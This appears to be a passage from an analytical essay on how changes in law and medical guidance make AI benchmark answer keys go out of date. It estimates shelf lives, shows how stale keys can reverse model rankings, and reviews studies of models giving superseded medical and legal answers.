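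Defenders of this approach can reply that people agree more readily on which considerations matter than on the verdict, and that the considerations change more slowly. Pain, pressure from relatives and capacity to decide were relevant to the New York patient before and after the law took effect. The reply seems plausible for assisted dying, but a list of considerations written by Oken's doctors in 1961 might have omitted the patient's right to know she had cancer.

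### Two questions in one item

All three positions are easier to apply when an item asks only one question. This invented item asks at least two:

> A terminally ill, mentally capable patient in England asks her doctor for drugs to end her life. Is it acceptable for the doctor to prescribe them? (a) Yes. (b) No.

Suppose the developer marks (b) as the correct answer because the Suicide Act 1961 makes assisting a suicide a crime. A model chooses (a) and explains that the prescription would be illegal in England but that the law should allow it. The test marks this answer wrong, although the model stated the law correctly. Another model could choose (b) because it treats helping anyone to die as always wrong, and be marked correct even if it could not state the English law.

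The developer could instead ask whether the prescription would have been lawful on 1 December 2026, and then whether it should be.

| Response | Original item, keyed "No" | Was it lawful? | Should it be lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a crime, and should be | Correct | Correct | Depends on the reasons |
| It was a crime, but should be lawful | Wrong | Correct | Depends on the reasons |
| It was lawful, and should be | Wrong | Wrong | Depends on the reasons |

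The original item gives the second and third responses the same mark, although only the third could mislead a patient about the law. "Acceptable" could also refer to whether the doctor should break the current law. That is a separate question, because someone can want a law repealed and still think doctors should obey it until it is.

MedLaw, the Austrian test, combines the questions by design, since it presents answers taken from law as judgements of right and wrong. Tests built on guidelines can also combine them. A document can show what the CDC recommends, but what a doctor should do also depends on the patient, as the CDC acknowledges.

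### Waiting before revising a key

A developer who follows every change immediately will sometimes have to change the answer key back. Waiting a year before revising would have avoided two corrections for the HIPAA rule on reproductive health records, and perhaps two for the British Medical Association's 2005 change of policy on assisted dying. It would have avoided none for drug possession in Oregon or cannabis in Britain, where the new rules lasted for years. All four changes were later reversed, so they can't show how often new standards fail to last.

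For a question about current law, waiting to see whether a rule lasts before updating the answer key saves work but doesn't make the key more accurate. In March 2025, telling a clinic to ignore the HIPAA rule because it might not last would have been bad legal advice.

Waiting to adopt new medical findings can improve accuracy because they are sometimes wrong. In 2001 a Belgian trial led by Greet Van den Berghe found that tight control of blood sugar reduced deaths in a surgical intensive care unit, and guidelines began to recommend it for intensive care more widely. In 2009 a much larger international trial, NICE-SUGAR, found that tight control increased deaths. A developer who had adopted the new advice immediately, or even after a year or two, would have rewarded harmful answers.

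Delay can also be deadly. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a systematic review of the evidence available by 1970 could have exposed the danger of putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, and that acting on it then might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK. For medical items, it is better to look at the strength of the evidence than to set a fixed waiting period, which would treat a single trial and a well-replicated finding alike.

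A recent vote is a poor reason to quickly revise the answer key for an ethical question. The British Medical Association's narrow vote for neutrality in 2021 is good evidence of its official policy but not of a settled view among doctors. Browne-Wilkinson warned that reopening old payments would undermine the public interest in closing transactions. Every correction to a benchmark raises a similar problem, because people must decide whether to reopen published comparisons. Goff's answer was to protect closed transactions through specific defences while accepting that a mistake had occurred.

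### The same day in another country

On 1 December 2026, a doctor could begin the process of prescribing lethal medication for an eligible patient in New York but not in London. This is the same kind of legal difference as the one between New York in July and New York in December. The change over time is easier to mistake for a correction because one answer comes after the other, while two countries' laws on the same day have no such order.

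Comparing places can help show what kind of change has occurred. If a country still advised parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, its advice would be wrong for the same reason that the old American advice was. Sweden's switch to driving on the right, however, does not make Britain wrong to drive on the left. Anyone who calls New York's old ban on assisted dying an ethical mistake should be prepared to say the same of England's present ban. Someone who regards both England's ban and New York's new law as legitimate choices has no reason to call the old ban an ethical mistake.

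Jersey's assisted dying law requires most patients to have six months or less to live, while the Isle of Man's allows twelve. Legislators on both islands had access to the same medical research, so the difference probably comes from how they weighed the risks or where they chose to draw the line, rather than from the evidence. This inference is weaker when local conditions differ, for example when comparing drug policy in a place where fentanyl has spread with policy in one where it has not.

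People using a model today may live in New York or London, so it has to be able to give the current answer for each. Users need last year's law less often, mostly for things that have already happened. For example, a company that sold an app in the EU for making nude images until 1 December 2026, and then withdrew it, would need to know what the AI Act prohibited on that day.

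## How fast do standards go out of date, and what does an old key do to a score?

A benchmark becomes less useful as its answer key falls behind current law and medicine. Medical researchers have measured how long published advice lasts with survival analysis, a method from patient studies that estimates what share of a group is still alive after each year. Here "death" means going out of date, which researchers have defined in quite different ways.

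### How long medical advice lasts

In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked whether 17 US clinical guidelines were still valid. They wrote to the 170 members of the original panels, 71 percent of whom replied, and searched for new evidence up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the team reached no conclusion about the last. Their survival analysis suggested that 10 percent of guidelines were outdated after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years. The agency's own report on the guidelines (AHRQ 2002) recommended withdrawing almost half of them. But a guideline can contain dozens of recommendations, so one that needs a major update may still give mostly sound advice.

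In 2007 Kaveh Shojania and colleagues published a similar analysis of 100 systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the relevant studies on a question. They looked for signals that a review needed updating, such as a main result gaining or losing statistical significance, an effect changing in size by at least half, or important new information about harm. Half the reviews had a signal within 5.5 years and 23 percent within two. For 7 percent, the signal had already appeared when the review was published. A signal doesn't always change what a doctor should do, because a treatment that works half as well as doctors thought may still be the best one available.

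The most useful study for benchmark developers, published by a Spanish team in 2014, followed individual recommendations, which are closer in size to a test item than a whole guideline is. The team sampled 113 recommendations from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity, and searched the literature again about four years after the original searches. Two clinicians and a methodologist judged whether any new study could trigger an update, and a recommendation counted as outdated from the date the first such study appeared. By that definition, 92.0 percent of recommendations were still valid after one year, 85.7 after two, 81.3 after three and 77.8 after four.

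Of the 113 recommendations, 25 needed an update, but new evidence changed the direction of only one, on drug treatment for depression. The other 24 might have needed, for example, a different strength or a narrower group of patients, and many test items built on them would have kept their answers. Most of the important new studies changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation. The judges also disagreed a great deal about which studies were important enough. The clinicians' agreement with the methodologist was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is perfect.

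Systematic reviews, too, can need a new edition without needing a new answer. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results of Cochrane Pregnancy* cites earlier research in which only 3 to 9 percent of updated reviews from Cochrane, an international network that produces them, had changed results and conclusions. Other figures mainly reflect how quickly researchers work. In *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, the median time to an update was 35.4 months for 204 reviews that pooled results on their main outcome. A team may publish an update long after the old review became misleading, or even if it never did. For fields where researchers publish a great deal, *Systematic online living evidence summaries* repeats an estimate that the median review stays up to date for just under three years.

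### How long law lasts

Studies of precedent have often measured how long courts keep citing a decision. Ryan Black and James Spriggs estimated in 2013 that US Supreme Court decisions lose roughly four-fifths of their citations between their first and twentieth years. But judges may stop citing a decision because a newer one states the same rule, or because nobody disputes it any more. Overruling is much rarer, and David Schultz counted only 145 times between 1789 and 2020 that the court reversed its own constitutional precedents, out of more than 25,000 decisions. A developer who treated a drop in citations as a sign that a benchmark item was outdated would therefore flag many items based on law that still applies.

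Legislatures change the law more often. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the statutes cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the text in force on 1 September 2026. In 50.7 percent of the decisions, at least one cited section had since changed or disappeared. The share was 67.1 percent for the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the collection go back to 1935, and 23.3 percent for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016. These figures depend heavily on the age of the cases, so they don't give a yearly rate.

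The main part of NitiBench, the team's earlier benchmark, has 3,729 questions about Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, based on the 2024 text. Two years later, 2.3 percent of its citations no longer matched the current text, including one to a section that the marriage equality act of 2025 had amended.

An amendment can change a law's wording without changing the answer to a question about it. Of the 759 items in NitiBench+ that rely on amended law, Akarajaradwong and colleagues classed 428 as changes to the rule and 331 as changes to the wording only. One Thai section used to divide a couple's property on divorce equally between "the man and the woman". It now refers to the spouses instead, but each still gets half. A 1999 amendment to the bankruptcy law changed little more than a cross-reference, but it removed a protection for some people who had bought property in good faith. A developer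 who judged amendments by how many words they changed would misclassify both.

### A formula for shelf life

A benchmark's shelf life is the time until the share of outdated items passes a stated tolerance. The simplest way to estimate it is to assume that every item has the same chance of going out of date in any given month, however old it is. The share of items still current after *t* years is then

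$$
S(t)=e^{-ht}
$$

where *h* is the yearly rate at which current items go out of date. The time until a share *q* is outdated is

$$
t_q=\frac{-\ln(1-q)}{h}
$$

The Spanish researchers summarised their result by saying that one recommendation in five goes out of date within three years. This gives *h* = −ln(0.8)/3, or about 0.074 a year. At that rate, a developer who accepts up to 10 percent of items being outdated would have to revise the key after about 1.4 years, and half the items would be outdated after about 9.3 years. The study's exact figure at three years was 18.7 percent, which lengthens these times to 1.5 and 10.0 years.

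The definition of "outdated" makes a far bigger difference.

| What counts as outdated | Observed | Yearly rate *h* | 10% outdated after | Half outdated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A review has a signal for updating | 23% in two years | 0.131 | 0.8 years | 5.3 years |
| A new study could change a recommendation | 20% in three years | 0.074 | 1.4 years | 9.3 years |
| The text of a cited Thai section has changed | 2.3% in two years | 0.012 | 9 years | 60 years |
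| A recommendation has changed direction | 1 of 113 in about four years | 0.002 | 47 years | Over 300 years |

The last row is not a reliable forecast, because it comes from a single recommendation. The true share over four years could plausibly be as high as 5 percent, which would cut the 47 years to about eight. But the table does show that how often an item needs rechecking depends on what kind of item it is. The last row is the closest match for an item that only tests whether to offer a treatment. A rubric that also gives points for the dose, the strength of the recommendation or the right group of patients will go out of date at a rate closer to the second row's.

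### Where a constant rate fails

Shekelle's results don't fit the formula. If half the guidelines went out of date in 5.8 years at a constant rate, 10 percent would have done so within the first 11 months. The team estimated that reaching 10 percent took 3.6 years. This may be because a guideline seems outdated only after several of its recommendations have changed.

In the Spanish study, the rate fell as the recommendations aged. About 8 percent went out of date in the first year, compared with about 4 percent of those still valid at the start of the fourth year during that year. Only 25 recommendations went out of date in total, so the drop could be due to chance. We would also expect a drop if disputed recommendations changed early and settled ones remained. Recommendations that had attracted more new studies were more likely to need an update.

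Questions in the same benchmark can go out of date at very different rates depending on their topic. MedGUIDE, released in 2025, tests clinical decisions against US cancer guidelines. Huang, Quan and colleagues had experts check it for *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026). The experts found that 92.2 percent of the questions on liver cancer still agreed with the latest guidance, but only 43.8 percent of those on the most common type of lung cancer did. The lung cancer guideline goes through four to six versions a year, and the liver cancer guideline goes through one to three. If both sets of questions started out equally current, the formula implies that the lung cancer questions went out of date about ten times as fast as the liver cancer questions.

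When items go out of date at different rates, an average rate can mislead a developer who uses it to predict further ahead. Suppose half the items in a test are contested and go out of date at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, while the other half are settled and do so at 0.01. After one year, 20 percent of the items are outdated. A developer who assumed a single constant rate based on that figure would expect 68 percent to be outdated after five years, but the true share would be 48 percent, almost all of them contested. It would be better to estimate the two groups separately and recheck the contested half more often.

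The formula also treats items as if they changed independently, but one statute can change many of them in a day. Suppose each of 100 items has a 10 percent chance of being outdated by next year. If the items are independent, usually between 4 and 16 will be outdated. If they all rest on the same statute, there is a 90 percent chance that none will be outdated and a 10 percent chance that all of them will. The average is 10 in both cases. Thailand replaced its main narcotics laws with a single code in December 2021, which probably explains why 69 of the 74 narcotics items in NitiBench+ rest on repealed law. Some of those 69 verdicts may still be correct, because a new code can restate an old offence, but someone would have to check each one.

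Sometimes the date of a possible change is already known. The Canadian item on assisted dying for mental illness has almost no chance of changing before 17 March 2027 and a real chance of changing on that day. The formula also doesn't account for outdated items becoming correct again, as happened with the HIPAA rule on reproductive health records. When standards often change back, the formula overstates how many items are outdated at any one time.

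### How an old key reverses a ranking

A small share of outdated items can change which model appears better. Suppose each test item has two possible answers. Model A gives the current answer 90 percent of the time on every item. Model B is right 88 percent of the time on items whose answers haven't changed, but on the changed items it gives the old answer 88 percent of the time.

Let *q* be the share of items that are outdated. Against the old key, model A loses points whenever it gives the current answer to a changed item, while B's score stays the same:

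$$
A_{\text{old}}=0.90(1-q)+0.10q=0.90-0.80q, \qquad B_{\text{old}}=0.88
$$

Against a corrected key, A keeps its 90 percent and B loses points:

$$
A_{\text{corrected}}=0.90, \qquad B_{\text{corrected}}=0.88(1-q)+0.12q=0.88-0.76q
$$

| Share of items outdated | A, old key | B, old key | A, corrected key | B, corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 90% | 88% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 86.1% |
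| 10% | 82% | 88% | 90% | 80.4% |
| 20% | 74% | 88% | 90% | 72.8% |

B comes out ahead under the old key once more than 2.5 percent of the items are outdated. At the rate of 0.074 a year, a test would reach that point in about four months. If only changes of direction matter, it would take about eleven years at the rate in the last row of the shelf-life table.

The threshold depends on how close the two models are and how often B gives the old answer. If B gave the old answer to only half of the changed items, the order would reverse when 4.8 percent of the items were outdated, instead of 2.5 percent. If A's true lead were ten points instead of two, and B scored 80 percent on both changed and unchanged items, more than 12.5 percent of the items would have to be outdated to reverse the order. Old keys are therefore most likely to change the order at the top of a leaderboard, where the best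 models are often only a point or two apart.

A larger test wouldn't solve this. With 1,000 items, 10 percent of them outdated, B would lead by six points on the old key, which is more than chance would normally produce. Adding 9,000 items with the same share outdated would only make the wrong ranking look more certain, because the usual error bars account for chance in which items a developer chose, but not for errors in the key.

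### A reversal in lung cancer

Something similar happened with MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions. Huang and colleagues trained a small model on current cancer guidance, using four question formats, and compared each trained version with the original model. They also built a newer test, SEER-Bench, which asks for the stage of a patient's cancer under current rules.

| Version of the model | MedGUIDE liver, mostly current key | MedGUIDE lung, mostly outdated key | SEER-Bench lung, current key |
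|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Trained on matching questions | 82.1% | 23.2% | 58.4% |
| Trained on multiple-select questions | 72.6% | 24.7% | 56.5% |
| Trained on fill-in-the-blank questions | 66.4% | 28.7% | 55.1% |
| Trained on short-answer questions | 67.9% | 26.8% | 53.2% |

On the test with the outdated lung cancer key, the original model came first and the version trained on matching questions came last. On the test with the current key, they swapped places. The two tests contain different questions, so this is weaker evidence than rescoring the same answers with a corrected key would be. But all four trained versions also beat the original on MedGUIDE's liver cancer questions, so it's unlikely that the training just made the model worse at this kind of test.

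High scores on an outdated key are suspect too. If 43.8 percent of the lung cancer answers are still current, a model that always followed the latest guidance would probably match the key on only about 44 percent of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model from Google, matched it on 85.1 percent. It must have chosen an outdated answer to roughly four questions in ten, although the current answer may not always have been among the options.

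An old key does less damage when graders give marks for reasoning. Akarajaradwong and colleagues asked 13 models about past court cases, giving them either the statute in force on the day of the decision or today's text, and scored the answers against the court's decision. With today's text, models scored on average 0.45 points out of 10 lower where the rule had changed and 0.79 points lower where the law had been repealed, but no lower where only the wording had changed. The old answers were right in this test because every case had a date, but a developer who published the same questions without dates would penalise models for knowing current law.

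The more capable models in the experiment lost the most points. Muse Glimmer 30B, which had the highest scores, lost 1.35 points on repealed law, while the weakest models lost less than half a point. An old key of this kind would make the gap between strong and weak models look smaller than it is.

### Five benchmarks of facts

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of ageing benchmarks. It covers five tests of factual knowledge and eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024. One question is which country has the most people. The answer in the 2023 key is China, but the correct answer is now India.

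The team used a model to pick out time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a factual answer that can change. It then searched the web for current answers in July 2025 and compared them with the old keys and with each model's responses. Its three measures all apply to the time-sensitive questions only:

- The dataset drift score is the share of questions where the old key differs from the current answer.
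- The evaluation misleading rate is the share where a model gives the current answer and the old key marks it wrong.
- The temporal alignment gap is the share of a model's responses that match current answers, minus the share that match the old key.

The misleading rate ranged from 7.6 to 24.1 percent, depending on the model and the benchmark. The alignment gap was positive in 70 percent of the comparisons, meaning the model agreed with current facts more often than with the key.

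An anonymous reviewer of the paper pointed out that time-sensitive questions are a minority in each of these benchmarks. Multiplying their share by the drift score gives the share of the whole dataset that is outdated.

| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score among those | Outdated share of whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
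| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

Jiang and colleagues replied that old answers can distort scores only on time-sensitive questions, so dividing by the whole dataset understates the problem. They added that some benchmarks supply outdated passages as well as outdated answers. The reviewer's figures are the right ones for interpreting a model's overall score, but the team's are more useful for judging whether a model keeps up with events.

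Two of the drift scores also appear to be wrong. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8 percent of the time-sensitive ones. On 17.1 percent of the time-sensitive questions, its answer was current but didn't match the old key, so it matched both on 60.7 percent. The key can't be outdated for those questions, so it could be outdated for at most 39.3 percent, well below the reported 63.8 percent. The Natural Questions score seems too low. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched either the old key or the current answer, but not both, on about 35 percent of the questions. The key and the current answer must differ on all of those, yet the reported drift score is 24.2 percent.

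The explanation may be a copying error, since both scores match, to two decimal places, another model's accuracy against current answers on the same two benchmarks. That model is Qwen2.5-14B. By the same reasoning, between 30 and 39 percent of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions are outdated, or 4 to 5 percent of the whole dataset. At least 3.6 percent of Natural Questions is outdated. These limits assume that the automated comparison of answers was reliable, and it agreed with human judges 97 percent of the time. The web search was less accurate. Reviewers accepted 89.5 percent of a sample of its answers, and a wrong search result can make a correct key look outdated.

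Even after these corrections, only TriviaQA stays below the 2.5 percent at which models A and B swap ranks. Unlike B, real models repeat some old answers and replace others. On TruthfulQA, using the current answers the team found would raise GPT-4o-mini's overall score by about three points and lower that of Llama-3-8B, a smaller model from Meta, by about one and a half. That would widen the gap between them by about four and a half points.

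The outdated passages had a larger effect. BoolQ normally gives a model a short passage with each question. Without the passage, GPT-4o-mini matched current answers 4.4 percentage points more often than it matched the old key, but with the passage it matched the old key 14.9 points more often. Jiang and colleagues treat this as old text misleading the model, but BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that follows the passage is doing the task as designed. The result matters more for benchmarks such as PrivaCI-Bench, where the supplied text can be a stored copy of a law.

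All five benchmarks test facts. The nearest comparison for judgements of harm is hate speech, where what counts as abusive changes with how people use language. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in two experiments on changing hate speech and found that results on fixed tests didn't match results on tests that took time into account.

Checking whether an item about assisted dying is out of date takes more work than checking which country has the most people, which a web search can usually settle. Someone would have to find the right jurisdiction's law, establish whether any change to it has taken effect, and decide whether that change affects the item's answer or only its wording. No published study appears to have done this for a whole benchmark of harm-weighing items, so the share that is outdated is unknown.

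## Do models keep giving superseded medical and legal answers?

In the worked example on old keys and rankings, whenever model B got a changed question wrong, it gave the old answer. A real model can go wrong about a change in more than one way, as three invented conversations about New York's assisted dying law, which took effect in August 2026, show:

- In December 2026 a patient with five months to live asks whether her doctor may prescribe lethal medication. The model replies that state law forbids it, because it doesn't know that the law has changed.
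- A lawyer asks whether a doctor who wrote such a prescription in June 2026 broke the law. The model says no, because New York allows it. It has applied the new law to old facts.
- A doctor pastes the new statute into the conversation and asks what to do next. The model explains that New York now permits the prescription and tells him the patient can collect the drug this afternoon. It has seen the change but left out the five-day wait.

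Only the reply to the patient was stale, meaning that it gave a superseded answer as though it were current. Telling the model about the new law would correct that reply, but it would not help the lawyer, whose question depends on the old law, or the doctor, who got a bad answer with the new law already on the screen.

### Medical verdicts that changed

For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a test called MedChangeQA from the abstracts of Cochrane systematic reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of these questions more than once, and the verdict changed for 512. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked and corrected all 512. One question is whether long-term antibiotics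 help prevent repeat urinary tract infections in children. Cochrane's reviewers called for better trials in 2011 and found in 2019 that the drugs may help a little.

Eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025, all now old, answered the questions from memory. Between 32 and 41 percent of each model's answers matched the outdated verdict, and Vladika and colleagues conclude that every model relied on outdated knowledge.

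These percentages only weakly support that conclusion. Each question has one current verdict, one outdated one and one that is neither, so a model picking at random would choose the outdated verdict a third of the time.

In its main comparison, the team scores each model's answers against both the outdated verdicts and the latest ones. It uses F1, which penalises a model for missing a verdict or giving it wrongly, averaged over the three verdicts. Six of the eight models scored higher against the outdated verdicts, by at most 4.8 points. But a model with no memory of old reviews can also score higher against them if it often answers "not enough information". That was the outdated verdict on 237 questions and the latest verdict on only 160, so a model that gave this answer every time would score about five points higher against the outdated verdicts, a bigger gap than any of those six models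 showed.

The models' explanations are better evidence. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that references to outdated studies were the most common reason for a wrong verdict, although they give no count.

They also looked for a cause in the training text of OLMo 2, the only one of the eight models with fully public training data. The titles of older reviews appeared in it more often than those of newer ones, probably because the older titles had more time to spread across the web. This could explain why, in the full set of 16,501 questions, five models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The models' training data ran into 2023, so the cutoff can't account for most of that decline.

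OLMo 2 itself doesn't fit this explanation well. It is the one model known to have been trained on more of the old reviews, yet it scored higher against the latest verdicts (33.2) than against the outdated ones (29.3).

### Guidelines with a year attached

TempoMed-Bench gives clearer evidence that models retain old guidance. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, gathered clinical guidelines that an organisation had issued more than once on the same topic. They used models to extract 721 differences between the latest version of a guideline and an earlier one, and to write a multiple-choice question about each difference. The options are the latest recommendation, the earlier one, two plausible recommendations that match neither version, and "I don't know". Each question includes the year of the latest guideline.

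The table shows what six of the 14 models chose. GPT-5, the newest of OpenAI's models in the test, dates from August 2025.

| Model | Latest recommendation | Outdated recommendation | Either of the other two | "I don't know" or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 0.5% |
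| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 3.6% |

All 14 models picked the outdated recommendation more often than the two invented ones combined. GPT-5 picked it five times as often, though if its mistakes had been blind guesses, it would have picked the invented ones twice as often as the outdated one. The invented options may have been easier to rule out, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, especially for GPT-5.

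These figures also show how an outdated answer key would affect the scores, because the models' answers stay the same and only the marking changes. GPT-5 beats Llama-3.2-3B by 17 points when marked against the latest guidelines, but loses by 12 when marked against the earlier ones. This is more direct evidence of a reversal than the lung cancer results, which compared two tests with different questions. But every question in TempoMed-Bench concerns a change in guidelines, so the effect on an ordinary benchmark would be much smaller.

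Accuracy was lower for more recent guidelines, but it fell gradually from year to year, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text than established ones, which other documents have cited for years. A model may also do fairly well on guidelines published after its cutoff, because trials and expert opinion often favour a change before a guideline adopts it.

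*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* found a sharp jump in accuracy between models trained before and after a guideline changed. Its 363 questions cover changes between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of a US guideline on treating COVID-19. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training ended before the second version, did significantly worse than models trained on later data. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all scored above 90 percent.

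The two results are compatible. People wrote a lot about COVID-19 treatment as it changed, so a model trained a few months later would have seen the new advice many times. People might take years to write as much about a revised guideline for a rarer disease. But the models that failed the COVID-19 test were also generally weaker than the ones that passed, so the training cutoff may not explain all of the improvement.

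### Agreeing with advice that nobody gave

A model can endorse outdated advice that it did not memorize in training. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 195 current recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a contradictory, supposedly outdated version of each. They used the pairs to create 4,290 patient scenarios, a benchmark they first called DriftMedQA and later ConflictMedQA.

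GPT-4o endorsed the current advice 90 percent of the time but rejected the invented old advice only about 40 percent of the time. It was more likely agreeing with whatever the scenario proposed than repeating something learned from old guidelines, because the researchers had just written the invented advice. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80 percent of the invented advice, although GPT-4o did better overall.

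If a model says yes when asked whether a superseded recommendation is sound, the tester can't tell whether it is recalling outdated information or just tends to agree. TempoMed-Bench largely avoids this problem by making the model choose between the old and new recommendations.

One published example comes closer to weighing harm. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a retrieval system for clinical questions. The paper includes an answer from the model Grok-4.20 about graded exercise therapy for ME/CFS, a long-term illness that causes severe fatigue. Patients on this therapy increase their activity in planned steps. In 2021, NICE, which publishes guidelines for England's health service, advised against offering it. Many patients had reported that it made them worse.

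Without retrieval, Grok-4.20 presented the therapy as established and recommended monitoring. It mentioned neither NICE's decision nor any disagreement between guidelines. A German health institute's assessment conflicts with NICE's, so a doctor in Berlin could defend recommending the therapy. But a patient deciding whether to risk getting worse would want to know that an official body had advised against it five years earlier. The paper uses this single answer to show the benefit of its own system, so we can't infer from it how often such omissions occur.

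### German law after an amendment

These errors are easier to separate in statutes, because an amendment has an exact date. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on German statutes covering civil, commercial, tax and building law, and criminal procedure. A model wrote questions from successive versions of each provision. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 questions and kept 312. They rejected, among others, questions where the old and new rules led to the same result.

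For 115 of the questions, the law changed after 1 November 2024, by which time the training data of the two models tested on them had ended. In one question, a tenant emails his landlord on 20 February 2025 to object to the termination of his lease. His objection is valid because since January 2025 an email has been enough, whereas before then he would have needed to sign a letter by hand.

The other 197 questions concern events before an amendment. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample on 3 March 2017 from a driver he suspects of being drunk, although a judge is available to authorise it. The order was unlawful at the time, but German law has let police order such samples themselves since 24 August 2017, so a model that applied the current rule would give the wrong answer.

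The models answered from memory, with web search, and with two forms of retrieval that took the date from the question and searched only the versions of the law in force on that date. The table shows how often they reached the right outcome. It leaves out 84 of the questions about earlier events. Those 84 required several provisions at once and were mostly harder.

| Model | Which law applies | From memory | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
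|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Changed after the cutoff | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Changed after the cutoff | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| GPT-5.2 | An earlier version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | An earlier version | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | An earlier version | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Another model marked the answers. A legal expert independently marked 192 of them and agreed closely with the model about the outcomes. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models than those in the table, but these also have training cutoffs.

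GPT-5.1 could have scored 40 percent without knowing two-fifths of the amendments. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no outcome, so guessing would be right about half the time on those. A model that correctly applied the old rule should have scored close to zero, since the reviewers wanted only questions where the amendment changed the result. None of GPT-5.1's 115 answers earned full marks for legal reasoning, so it must have reached many of its correct outcomes through faulty reasoning. A benchmark that marked only the final "lawful" or "unlawful" would have given it credit for all of them.

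The instructions may have lowered the models' scores when they answered from memory. The instructions told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, although this condition provided none, and to reply with a fixed sentence if they had too little information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave that reply to 22 of the 115 questions, and GPT-5.1 never did. Leaving out these refusals raises Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy from 24 to 30 percent. A person asking about the tenant would have been better off with a refusal than with a confident statement of the old rule.

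When date-filtered retrieval gave them the right version, both models answered more than four-fifths of the post-cutoff questions correctly. Most of their errors without it therefore came from not having the amended text, rather than from the questions being too hard.

### Applying the new law to old facts

Updating a model does not fix its errors on questions that depend on an earlier version of a law, and may make them worse. GPT-5.2's training data should have included material on the 2017 change to the blood-sample rule, but a question about the officer in March 2017 has to be answered under the earlier rule. On such questions, GPT-5.2 reached the right outcome from memory half the time, and only 35 percent of its answers got full marks for applying the right version of the law.

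Web search didn't reliably help. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 28 points. Prior and colleagues split the questions about earlier law at October 2014. With web search, the models scored about 20 to 24 points higher on the more recent questions. Without it, the difference was only about four to six points and was not statistically significant.

This suggests that the problem comes more from what search engines return than from a bias in the models towards recent law. A search for a German provision tends to return the current text, even if the question is about 2009. Prior and colleagues describe their evidence for such a bias as mixed.

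Medical questions show a similar weakness. Guan and colleagues changed the year in each TempoMed-Bench question to that of the earlier guideline, so that the older recommendation became the correct answer. Accuracy fell to between 25 and 54 percent of its former level, depending on the model. GPT-5's fell from about 80 percent to 38. (The 80 percent appears to leave out unusable answers and "I don't know", which would explain why it is higher than the 70.7 percent in the earlier table.)

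Search tools helped GPT-5 more with earlier guidelines than with the latest ones. With ToolUniverse, its accuracy on earlier guidelines rose from 38 to 52 percent. With Biomni, it rose only to 44 percent, and accuracy on the latest guidelines fell by three percentage points. Guan and colleagues describe one failure in which the model found the right guideline but also retrieved web pages that conflicted with it.

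Guan and colleagues also paired recommendations from revised guidelines with the recommendations they replaced. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked models whether the most recent guideline at the time supported each recommendation. In the year of the revision, a model's answer should change from no to yes for the new recommendation and from yes to no for the old one. The published percentages imply 55 cases, and GPT-5 switched both answers at about the right time in only two of them.

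That is a very strict test, because each case requires 54 answers. A model that was right 98 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would complete only about a third of the cases without a mistake. The expected answers are also doubtful for the earliest years. The test counts "yes" to the old recommendation as correct in every year before the revision, which seems to include years before the old guideline came out.

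The kinds of error are more informative than the low score. In seven of the 55 cases, GPT-5 accepted the latest recommendation and rejected the earlier one for every year back to 2000. It never accepted the earlier recommendation and rejected the latest one for all of those years.

### Seeing a change without carrying it through

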